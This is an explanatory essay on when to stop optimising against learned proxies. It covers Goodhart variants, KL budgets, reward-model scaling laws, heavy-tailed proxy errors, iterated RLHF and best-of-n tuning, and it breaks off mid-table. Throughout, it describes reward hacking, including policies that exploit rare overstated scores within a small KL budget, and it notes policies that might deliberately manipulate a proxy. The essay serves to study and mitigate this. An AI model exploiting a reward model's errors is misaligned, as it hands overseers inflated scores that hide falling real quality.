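# When to stop optimising against a learned model

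## Optimising against a learned model, and what a stopping rule must decide

Optimising against a learned model means searching for the answer, design or action that a trained model scores highest. People do this when the quantity they care about is too slow or expensive to measure at every step. A company training a chatbot wants answers that people find helpful, but it cannot pay someone to judge every answer the chatbot produces in training. A protein engineer wants an enzyme that works, but testing each candidate takes laboratory time. Both fit a model to the measurements they can make, then have a computer search for whatever that model scores highest.

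The *true objective* is the quantity one wants to improve, and the *proxy* is the learned model that stands in for it. Engineers usually call a proxy a *surrogate*. People who train language models call theirs a *reward model*, which is a network trained on human or machine judgements to score answers. Over any stretch of optimisation, the *predicted gain* is the rise in the proxy's score and the *real gain* is the rise in the true objective. The *overstatement* is the proxy's score for the chosen candidate minus that candidate's true value.

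Every proxy is wrong somewhere, and a search for high scores tends to find the places where its scores are too high. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage is not much use as practical advice. The proxy does carry information, so it is worth optimising against to some extent, but the adage gives no way to decide how far to go.

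Studying that question is difficult because it requires the same measurements that were too expensive in the first place. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by treating the scores of a large reward model, the *gold reward model*, as the truth. They used this 6-billion-parameter model to label the training data for smaller proxy models, and could then score any answer with both the gold model and a proxy at almost no cost.

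### Ways of pushing, and a measure of distance

The simplest method, *best-of-n*, draws n candidates from a generator, scores them with the proxy, and keeps the top one, leaving the generator unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the generator, which is then called the *policy*. The policy produces answers, the proxy scores them, and training repeatedly adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Gradient ascent changes the design itself. If a design is a list of numbers and the proxy is a neural network, one can calculate which small change to those numbers would raise the score fastest, make the change, and repeat. Best-of-n can only return something the starting generator might have produced anyway, while reinforcement learning and gradient ascent can end up far from anything in the proxy's training data.

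For methods that act on a whole distribution of outputs, the usual gauge of distance travelled is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the optimised policy P and the starting policy Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The distance is the average, over outputs x drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of x's new probability to its old one. Identical policies are at distance zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A policy that drops the worse half of the original's outputs and keeps the rest in the same proportions is at a distance of log 2, about 0.69 nats.

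For best-of-n there is a formula. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score, with u running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw has a flat density over u, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the log of that ratio gives

log n − (n−1)/n

or about 3.6 nats for n = 100. Many papers treat this as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that draws never tie, and language models do repeat themselves: if a model always gives the same answer to a question, picking the best of 100 copies moves it nowhere, whatever the formula gives. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods with each other. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used up far more of it than best-of-n did for a similar amount of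 optimisation.

### Noise that calls only for a discount

Suppose the true value X of a candidate follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy's score is X + Z, where Z is independent standard normal noise. We draw 100 candidates and keep the one with the highest score. The scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal averages 2.51, so the winner's score averages about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55.

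How much of that is real? X and Z enter the sum in exactly the same way, so given the sum, each should account for half of it. The winner's true value averages about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is luck. (Someone who could select on the truth directly would get 2.51.)

When the variances differ, the split is in proportion to them. For normal variables, and noise that averages zero, the expected true value of a candidate with score s is

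E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has three times the variance of the truth, only a quarter of the apparent advantage is real. Searching harder in the equal-variance case gives this:

| Candidates drawn | KL divergence, upper bound (nats) | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
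| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Half the predicted gain is false in every row. But the true value never falls.

Economists call this overstatement the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins, and that estimate is usually too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same name to best-of-n. Decision analysts call it the *optimizer's curse*, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). That paper starts with three options, all truly worth zero, each with an unbiased estimate whose error has a standard deviation of one. The expected disappointment from choosing the option with the highest estimate, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is 0.85. The curse weakens when the options really do differ, because the best one then tends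 to have the highest estimate. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, according to a correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007), rather than the 0.22 originally printed.

Their Bayesian remedy is to start with a prior over true values and shrink each estimate towards it, as the formula above does. An alternative is cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another to estimate its value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several ways of correcting a winner's estimated value and finds that cross-fitting does best when the options are similar.

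If every score is equally noisy, shrinking them all by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so the same candidate wins but should be expected to deliver less. If the noise is uneven, the choice can change. With a prior variance of 1, a score of 4 with noise variance 3 shrinks to 1, while a score of 3 with noise variance 1 shrinks to 1.5, so the candidate with the lower original score is the better choice. Neither correction gives a reason to stop searching. The right response to well-behaved noise is to trust the proxy less and keep searching for as long as the search is worth the effort.

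### What makes the truth fall

Normal noise can't make the true objective turn downwards, so a downturn must have another cause. Gao and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own experiments, in which the gold score rose and then fell, and they attribute most of the fall to the proxy failing on answers unlike its training data.

For example, suppose a design has one adjustable number x and its true value is 2x − x². The engineer has only tested designs with x between 0 and 0.2. The x² term never exceeds 0.04 in that range, so a proxy that learns the straight line 2x does very well on any test drawn from it. But the proxy's slope is 2 everywhere, so gradient ascent on it keeps increasing x without ever reaching a stopping point. The true value peaks at 1 when x = 1, where the proxy predicts 2, and falls back to zero at x = 2, where the proxy predicts 4. Multiplying the proxy's predictions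 by a constant discount, such as a half, doesn't help, because they still rise with x.

The true value can also fall when the candidates remain familiar, if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect of selection differs greatly between kinds of independent error. Suppose a good candidate has a true value of 1 and a mediocre one has a true value of 0. Under standard normal noise, the good candidate is about 7 times more likely to clear a bar of 2 on the proxy and about 110 times more likely to clear a bar of 5, so raising the bar keeps improving the selection. Under exponential noise, the ratio settles at a constant, so once the bar is high enough, raising it further doesn't improve the selection.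 El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this *weak* Goodhart, in which the proxy keeps rising while the true value levels off.

When the error follows a power law, the ratio shrinks as the bar rises. With the exponent they use in their plots, the good candidate is between 5 and 6 times as likely to clear a bar of 2, less than twice as likely to clear a bar of 5, and only 3% more likely to clear a bar of 100. Almost everything that clears a very high bar does so because of a huge error, which could have happened to any candidate. The expected value of a bounded goal therefore climbs at first, then drops sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection, which they call *strong* Goodhart.

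El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a strict rule of thumb from this. If the proxy and the goal have correlation ρ, harm can begin when one keeps a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1). A correlation of 0.9 allows keeping roughly the top half, while keeping the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. I would not rely on these numbers outside the case that produced them, because they change enormously with the assumptions. When the goal follows a power law too, their plot shows harm starting at around one candidate in four million, whereas the rule puts it near one in 256.

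Staying close to the starting policy does not give full protection either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward, arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, and true value no better than at the start. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormously overstated score. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is unbounded, loosening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

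To find out which kind of error real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of token sequences with two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the result for one model on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for sequences with extreme scores and found none extreme enough to exploit at low divergence. These results are mildly reassuring about two fairly small models. But the theorems that guarantee good outcomes also require the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues concede that this condition seems not to hold in practice.

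I think independence is the assumption that matters most. While it holds, selecting for a high score can waste effort but cannot do worse on average than picking at random, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to clear the bar. Without independence, selection can do worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, yet strong enough selection drives the goal to minus infinity because the errors have the heaviest tails among the worst candidates. They also simulate a simple recommender system whose proxy underestimates how much recommendations shape the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

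Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, supply the usual names for these causes:

- *Regressional*: selecting for the proxy also selects for its noise, as in the example with 100 candidates.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal breaks down, as with the straight-line proxy.
- *Causal*: someone acts on a feature that merely goes along with quality. Informative answers may tend to be long, and padding an answer does not make it informative.
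- *Adversarial*: another agent, with its own goals, exploits the metric.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat ("just use Bayes!") and extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate. This holds for normal noise. Heavy-tailed noise also produces regressional Goodhart, but then Bayes helps only someone who knows the shape of the tail, and ordinary samples provide less information about the tail than about any other part of the distribution.

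### What a stopping rule has to decide

There are three different situations in which one ought to stop, and it is easy to run them together.

Sometimes the remaining gain is too small to justify further optimisation. In the table above, going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 raises true value by 0.43 but takes 9,000 extra draws. That gain is real, but it isn't worth pursuing if each draw takes enough time or compute. Deciding whether to stop for this reason requires an estimate of *headroom*, the real gain still available from further optimisation or better selection.

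Sometimes the proxy score keeps rising after the true objective has levelled off, as happens under exponential noise. Further optimisation then wastes computation and inflates everybody's expectations, but it doesn't make the chosen candidate worse.

Sometimes the true objective is falling. The amount of optimisation at which it was highest is the *turning point*, and any optimisation beyond that is *over-optimisation*. Stopping is then not enough, because the best candidate came earlier and one has to return to it.

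The proxy's score rises while true quality improves, and keeps rising after quality levels off and starts to fall, so the score alone isn't enough to decide when to stop. A stopping rule therefore needs another *signal*, such as KL divergence, disagreement among several proxies, or a fresh measurement of quality, and a *threshold*, the value of that signal at which to stop. It also needs some *access to true quality*, because otherwise the threshold is a guess.

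That access can come at different times. A *divergence budget* is a limit on KL divergence fixed before the run, and people use the truth when they choose the limit based on earlier runs. In a *held-out check*, they measure quality during the run in a way the optimiser does not train on. *Ensemble disagreement* is the spread of scores that several separately trained proxies give the same candidate. It takes little computation but cannot reveal a mistake that all the proxies share.

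A stopping rule would also be easier to choose if we knew that the true objective changes direction only once. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under some mathematical conditions, the expected true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction once. Even then, the reward may fall before it rises, and a rule that stops at the first decline would stop too soon. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who select by a threshold instead, saw the true objective rise, fall and then rise higher than before when the error was log-normal, although they warn that the computation may not be reliable.

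Stopping too late can lose as much true value as stopping too early, and it is harder to notice. In the toy design problem, stopping at x = 0.5 and stopping at x = 1.5 both give a true value of 0.75, a quarter short of the best available. But the proxy gives 1 at x = 0.5 and 3 at x = 1.5, so the engineer who overshoots sees a higher score, even though it overstates the true value by nine times as much. If the engineer has saved the earlier designs and can measure a few of them, overshooting wastes little more than computer time. Without those measurements, the engineer builds the last design because it has the highest score.

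## Limiting how far a language model moves from its starting point

The easiest way to decide when to stop training a language model is to measure how far it has moved from its starting point, because nobody has to judge any answers. The trainer can estimate the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one from a sample of the current policy's answers and the probabilities that each policy gives them.

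A trainer can limit how far the policy moves from its starting point in two ways. The first is to set a maximum divergence and end the run when the policy reaches it. The second is to use a *KL penalty*, which subtracts a multiple of log(P/Q) from each answer's proxy score, where P and Q are the answer's probabilities under the current and starting policies. The policy then moves away from its starting point only where the proxy score rises by enough to outweigh the penalty.

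Both rest on the same reasoning. The reward model usually learned from the starting policy's answers, so its scores should be most reliable for similar answers. Distance from the starting policy is therefore a rough guide to how unreliable the scores are.

### Two curves with a peak

Gao and colleagues measured the point at which the true objective stops rising and starts to fall. They had a policy write pairs of answers to the same prompts and used the 6-billion-parameter gold model to pick the better answer in each pair, collecting 100,000 comparisons. They held back a tenth of these for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, both by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout.

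Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and count the gold score R from zero at the start. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs and β how strongly it bends back down. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and β fell smoothly enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak gold score from the proxy's size.

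Many formulas with two free constants can fit a curve that rises and then falls, so correctly predicting new data is better evidence for a formula than fitting existing data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula still matched the results. The reinforcement learning formula was tested less strictly, since they chose it after seeing the data. It also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. A version with log(1 + d) fixes this, but it extrapolated substantially worse.

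The turning points follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). Take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,400 candidates. Doubling d from there wipes out the whole gain:

| Candidates drawn | KL divergence (nats) | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
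| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 196 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Drawing 196 billion answers to a question is impractical. With constants like these, drawing too many candidates in best-of-n mostly wastes computation, and even using 60,000 loses only 7% of the best available gain.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. The same α and β now give a peak near 3,000 nats, so constants fitted to one method are useless for the other. More sensible invented values, α = 1 and β = 1/3, put the peak at d = 7.39, or about 55 nats, with a true gain of 2.46. Because α/β is in an exponent, a small error in β moves the estimated peak a long way. Underestimating β by a tenth puts the estimate at 106 nats. However, the curve is so flat near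 the top that stopping there loses only 7% of the gain.

So a trainer who has these curves doesn't need to set the budget very precisely. But the curves are difficult to get, because they require true scores at a range of distances, which the trainer was trying to do without. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. This suggests that a trainer could find the budget on a small policy and apply it to a large one, although they tried only those two sizes.

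### A KL penalty as a form of early stopping

Most of those runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths to reinforcement learning, the gold score at any given distance from the starting model stayed the same. A stronger penalty made the run settle closer to the start. In their setup, stopping a run without a penalty early would therefore have given the same true quality as adding a penalty, in fewer steps.

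At equal distance, though, the penalised policy had the higher proxy score, so its overstatement was larger. In an online discussion of the paper, the first author, posting as leogao, guessed that penalised runs need many more steps to cover the same distance and that "those extra steps do something weird". In the same post, leogao expressed less confidence in this finding than in the paper's others, because it rests on overlapping curves and did not hold with some other training hyperparameters.

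The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance but requires more training steps. The two accounts can't both be true in general. Because the result is so sensitive to settings, it is safest for a trainer not to count on the penalty to do more than stop the policy earlier. The textbook also notes that a very large KL divergence can mean a bug or a broken model, which is another reason to watch it.

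Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that recent projects have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as checking a mathematical answer against the known one, because it slows training and may not help. They warn that dropping it is risky when the reward comes from a learned model, and propose penalising the size of the training gradient instead. They reason that a proxy's false peaks tend to be sharp, so that small changes to the policy alter the score a great deal, while a true peak should be broader. In one run, they trained a small model to solve arithmetic problems, with a language model judging its answers. The gradient grew just as the model began getting high scores for wrong answers and its true reward collapsed. Penalising the gradient prevented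 the collapse.

The gradient's size may therefore be a warning sign, although Ackermann and colleagues used it as a penalty rather than a signal to stop. Their proof covers continuous actions, whereas words are discrete, and it gives no guarantee where the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region.

### Nats that buy nothing

A KL budget that works for one optimisation method is a poor guide to the right budget for another. Under best-of-n, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues found that under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from where the last one ended. Reinforcement learning therefore uses many more nats than best-of-n.

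Some of those nats have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the starting policy opens one answer in a thousand with the word "Certainly", and training makes the new policy open every answer that way while changing nothing else. The new policy has moved log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than the best-of-n budget in the table, yet the proxy score and the true quality may not have changed. A well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats.

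Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of against distance from the starting model. With reinforcement learning, the proxy score initially exceeded the gold score by more, but the gold score reached a higher peak.

Even for a single method, distance from the starting policy is an imperfect guide to where the proxy works. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares a KL penalty with a method that estimates which answers the reward model's training data covered and keeps the policy within that region. With the penalty, the gold score began to fall at fairly short distances. With the other method, the policy moved further without over-optimisation. The likely explanation is that the reliable region extends further from the starting policy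 in some directions than in others, so a distance limit tight enough to keep the policy inside it in every direction also rules out some useful moves.

### Refreshing the reward model

If the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers, one remedy is to make them familiar. The trainer stops part of the way, collects new comparisons on the current policy's answers, trains a new reward model on them, and carries on. The reinforcement learning curve gives an estimate of what this is worth. Split a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and adding up the k rounds gives

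d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing the model over k rounds adds βd log k to the gain. With α = 1 and β = 1/3, covering the distance to the old peak in four rounds raises the gain there from 2.46 to 5.88. The peak also moves to k times its old distance, where the gain is k times the old maximum. Refreshing does not change α, so it does not remove the ordinary selection of noise.

The formula can't hold for every k, since the gain would then grow without limit as the number of rounds increases. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once each round became too short. They also assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together.

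Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), ran the procedure for four rounds. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, as expected from the formula, but for most versions of the procedure the gains faded after the third round. A little over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every version they tried. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives.

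Their results also cast doubt on the assumption that the distances add up. That assumption requires each round to start from the previous round's policy, but in their runs a policy that had gone wrong in an early round often failed to recover later. Restarting from the original policy each round was more robust, though it left less room for improvement. Refreshing the reward model later therefore doesn't justify optimising past the turning point in the first round.

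### How the budget should grow with the data

Neither curve accounts for the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, although more comparisons should keep it reliable for longer. Gao and colleagues saw very little improvement over chance below about 2,000 comparisons and steady improvement above that, but they found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a rule for the achievable gain, which grows like √min{log M, K} with M comparisons and a budget of K nats.

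Their model is a pool of possible answers whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The annotators make their M comparisons without knowing which prompt will come, and the starting policy chooses among the relevant answers without any knowledge of their value. No policy within K nats of it can gain more than

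σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof limits the policy's gain in two ways, first by its distance from the starting policy and then by the amount of data. The starting policy's choice doesn't depend on the answers' true values, so the true value of its answer behaves like a single normal draw. A standard inequality from information theory then limits the gain of a policy K nats away to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, which is σ√(2K) at the best t. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data provide no information about any other answer, so on average those are worth no more than the starting policy's choice. At best, the policy picks the highest of 2pM normal draws, which exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

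To show that a policy can come close to this ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use all the comparisons to compare every pair in a group of about √(2M) answers, which ranks the whole group. The policy then draws e^K of the relevant ranked answers at random and takes the best. This moves it at most K nats from its starting point and gains roughly σ√(2K), until K reaches about log(p√(2M)) and the relevant ranked answers run out. When the annotators make random errors, ranking the answers by their share of wins does nearly as well once the group is large.

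A trainer would struggle to set a budget with these bounds. Suppose M = 300,000 and p = 0.1. The upper bound stops rising at log(60,001), about 11.0 nats, and the lower bound at log(77.5), about 4.35 nats. In best-of-n, these correspond to drawing about 163,000 and 210 candidates respectively. At these values of M and p, the upper bound allows a gain of 4.7σ, but the constant in the finite-data proof guarantees less than 0.2σ. p is also an idealisation, and nobody knows how to measure it for a real set of prompts.

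The rate of growth still holds. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the upper bound's limit by 2.3 nats and the lower bound's by 1.15, so a trainer who has found a good budget for one dataset should raise it only slightly for a much larger one.

The bounds also differ from Gao's curves in that they describe gains levelling off rather than true value declining. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof scores each answer at its expected true value given all the comparisons. With such a proxy, predicted and real gain are equal on average, and a larger budget eventually stops helping but never lowers the true value. A decline requires a worse proxy, as real ones are. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows that fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood, the usual method, is enough to cause over-optimisation when the data are finite. If an answer appears in only one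 comparison and wins it, nothing in the data holds its score down, and a policy optimised hard enough will find it.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts that people had put to chatbots on a public comparison site, sampled 600 answers to each, and paired the answers into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. They then used the gold scores on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each, to find the highest gain each proxy could deliver.

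For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A line in plain log M explained 99.0%, and fit very slightly better than √log M when the labels contained random errors. The two are hard to tell apart with ten proxies per curve, because √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range of data. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, √log M fit better than log M by a statistically significant margin. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation with error-free labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones.

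These fits are good evidence that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence about budgets, because they concern the height of the peak and not the distance at which it occurs. The largest n corresponds to 8 nats, so the experiment could not have revealed a peak at 11. The optimisation was also gentle, using either best-of-n or a reweighting of the same 8,192 answers that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Aouad and colleagues say that human preferences and actual policy training still need to be tested.

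### High scores at a short distance

All of this assumes that a policy near its starting point can't do much to weaken the link between the proxy and the true objective. Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed errors, discussed in the last section, shows that this assumption can fail. Their construction raises the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, which raises the average score by about c or more. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point, in nats, is then roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much more likely those high-scoring answers have become.

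Suppose the starting model's probability of scoring above t follows a heavy-tailed power law, t⁻³. It then scores above one million once in a quintillion tries. A new policy that does so once in 100,000 tries raises the average score by at least 10 but moves only about 0.0003 nats from the starting model. If the probability falls exponentially instead, raising the average by 10 in this way requires moving about 10 nats, however high t is. A KL limit therefore also limits the proxy score when the tail is light, but not when it is heavy.

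A fixed budget may even make matters worse. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy with three adjustable properties: how good its ordinary answers are, how often it exploits an error, and how large the exploited errors are. Once the errors are large enough, the policy can raise its average score most within the budget by using its nats on the errors instead of on ordinary quality. They think the true value would then probably end up near where it started. Their argument is informal, and they note that the policies in their theorem are only some of the high-scoring ones, so real training might never find them.

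A budget still limits how much true value a policy can lose. If true values are roughly normal, the inequality in the previous proof works in both directions, so a policy K nats from its starting point can't have lost more than σ√(2K). At 0.01 nats, the limit is about 0.14σ, which is a useful guarantee. At 6.25 nats, it is 3.5σ, and a loss that large would be a disaster. Tight budgets protect quality by keeping the policy nearly unchanged, which also rules out most of the possible gain.

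The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed mostly to have light tails, and the best exploit their search found was of little use. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from an ordinary chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average score. Better exploits may exist, because the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences.

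Gao's gold scores fell, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Either OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than these two or, as Kwa and colleagues think more likely, the errors were not independent. One of their examples shows how dependence can limit the gain from selection even when errors have light tails. In it, true values are standard normal, and the proxy is exact except for answers with true values between −1 and 1, whose scores include normal noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all extremely high scores belong to these middling answers, so however hard one selects, the average true value never exceeds 1. Checking a reward model's tails is therefore worthwhile, but finding light tails does not make a KL budget safe.

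### The same hump without a reward model

Some training methods have no separate reward model to over-optimise. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its relatives train the policy directly on the comparisons. The log-ratio log(P/Q), where P and Q are an answer's probabilities under the trained and starting policies, replaces the reward model's score, and training raises it for preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

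Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of KL constraint, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. This win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Many runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the three methods. This differs from Gao's finding that policy size hardly matters, perhaps because in direct training the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network, so enlarging one enlarges the other.

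Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about equally well, and Gao's best-of-n curve has that form. The rise and fall of the curve and its dependence on the square root therefore look general, though the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula may not be.

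The most useful result for choosing when to stop is that the measurements that training already produces don't show when summary quality peaks. Rafailov and colleagues compared the quality of the summaries with the training loss, and with how accurately the implicit reward picks the preferred answer. For two of the methods they found almost no relationship, and for IPO they found one only because larger models did better on every measure.

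Their explanation is that very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss depends only on how the first two compare, so it is equally low for a policy that splits its answers evenly between them and for one that always gives the third answer, which no annotator has seen.

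### What a gold model leaves out

All the measured curves in this section used a model, called the gold model, as the judge, which makes over-optimisation look easier to solve than it is with human judges. leogao lists three gaps between a trained policy and what its makers want: the reward model is less valid on unfamiliar answers, it captures its training data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people want, because annotators reward things that merely look good. Experiments with a gold model reproduce the first two gaps but not the third, because they treat the gold model's preferences as the truth. leogao thinks the third gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty.

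Researchers try to make the gold model a more realistic stand-in for human preferences by making it much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a paper on combining several proxies, explains that this size gap mimics human preferences being too complex for any finite network to capture. But the two models can still be related. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both and trained the proxy on the gold model's choices. They list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. They also expect that their formulas may fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

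The gold model also makes mistakes. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which got −0.34. This is the kind of failure the experiment was built to detect. Among 30,000, it picked an answer describing a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave that answer 0.55, its highest score in the published sample. Scores on single questions are noisy, and the curves show averages over many questions. But when the proxy and the gold model both overrate the same kind of nonsense, the gold score keeps rising after people would have seen the answers get worse, and a budget taken from the gold curve is too large.

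## Choosing how many answers to sample and rank

Best-of-n has one setting, the number of answers to draw, so a stopping rule for it is a rule for choosing n. The best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted gives the best n once its two constants are estimated, but only if the true objective follows the curve's formula. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, doesn't need a formula. It uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate the n with the highest expected true score.

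### Percentiles instead of scores

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the proxy's scores, since doubling them all leaves the same answer on top. HedgeTune therefore replaces each score with its percentile u, the same ranking from 0 to 1 that gave the KL formula for best-of-n. On that scale the winner of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u, the expected true reward of best-of-n is

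V(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

Suppose r(u) = u − u⁹. True reward then rises with the proxy's score up to the 76th percentile, where it is 0.68, and falls to zero at the very top. The integral comes to

V(n) = n/(n+1) − n/(n+9)

The expected true quality of the answer the proxy ranks highest is 0.40 with one sample, peaks at 0.50 with three, and falls to 0.07 with 100. Although the proxy ranks answers correctly over the lower three-quarters of the range, its top choice from ten samples averages 0.38, which is worse than picking an answer at random.

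To find the peak in general, differentiate V(n) with respect to n and set the result to zero:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. This percentile is the 72nd for n = 3 and the 99th for n = 100. Raising n slightly shifts probability from answers below it to answers above it, and at the turning point the resulting loss and gain in true reward cancel out. In the example, the integral equals 1/(n+1)² − 9/(n+9)², which is zero at n = 3.

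### How many turning points there can be

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that the expected true reward changes direction at most once has two conditions on the selection method. A stronger setting must shift probability steadily towards higher percentiles, and the rate at which it does so, 1/n + ln u for best-of-n, must rise with u. The theorem's only conditions on the true reward are that it is bounded and never negative. This leaves four possible shapes, and they tell them apart by the slope of r(u) at its two ends:

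| Shape | Slope at u = 0 | Slope at u = 1 | Example r(u) | V(1) | V(3) | V(100) |
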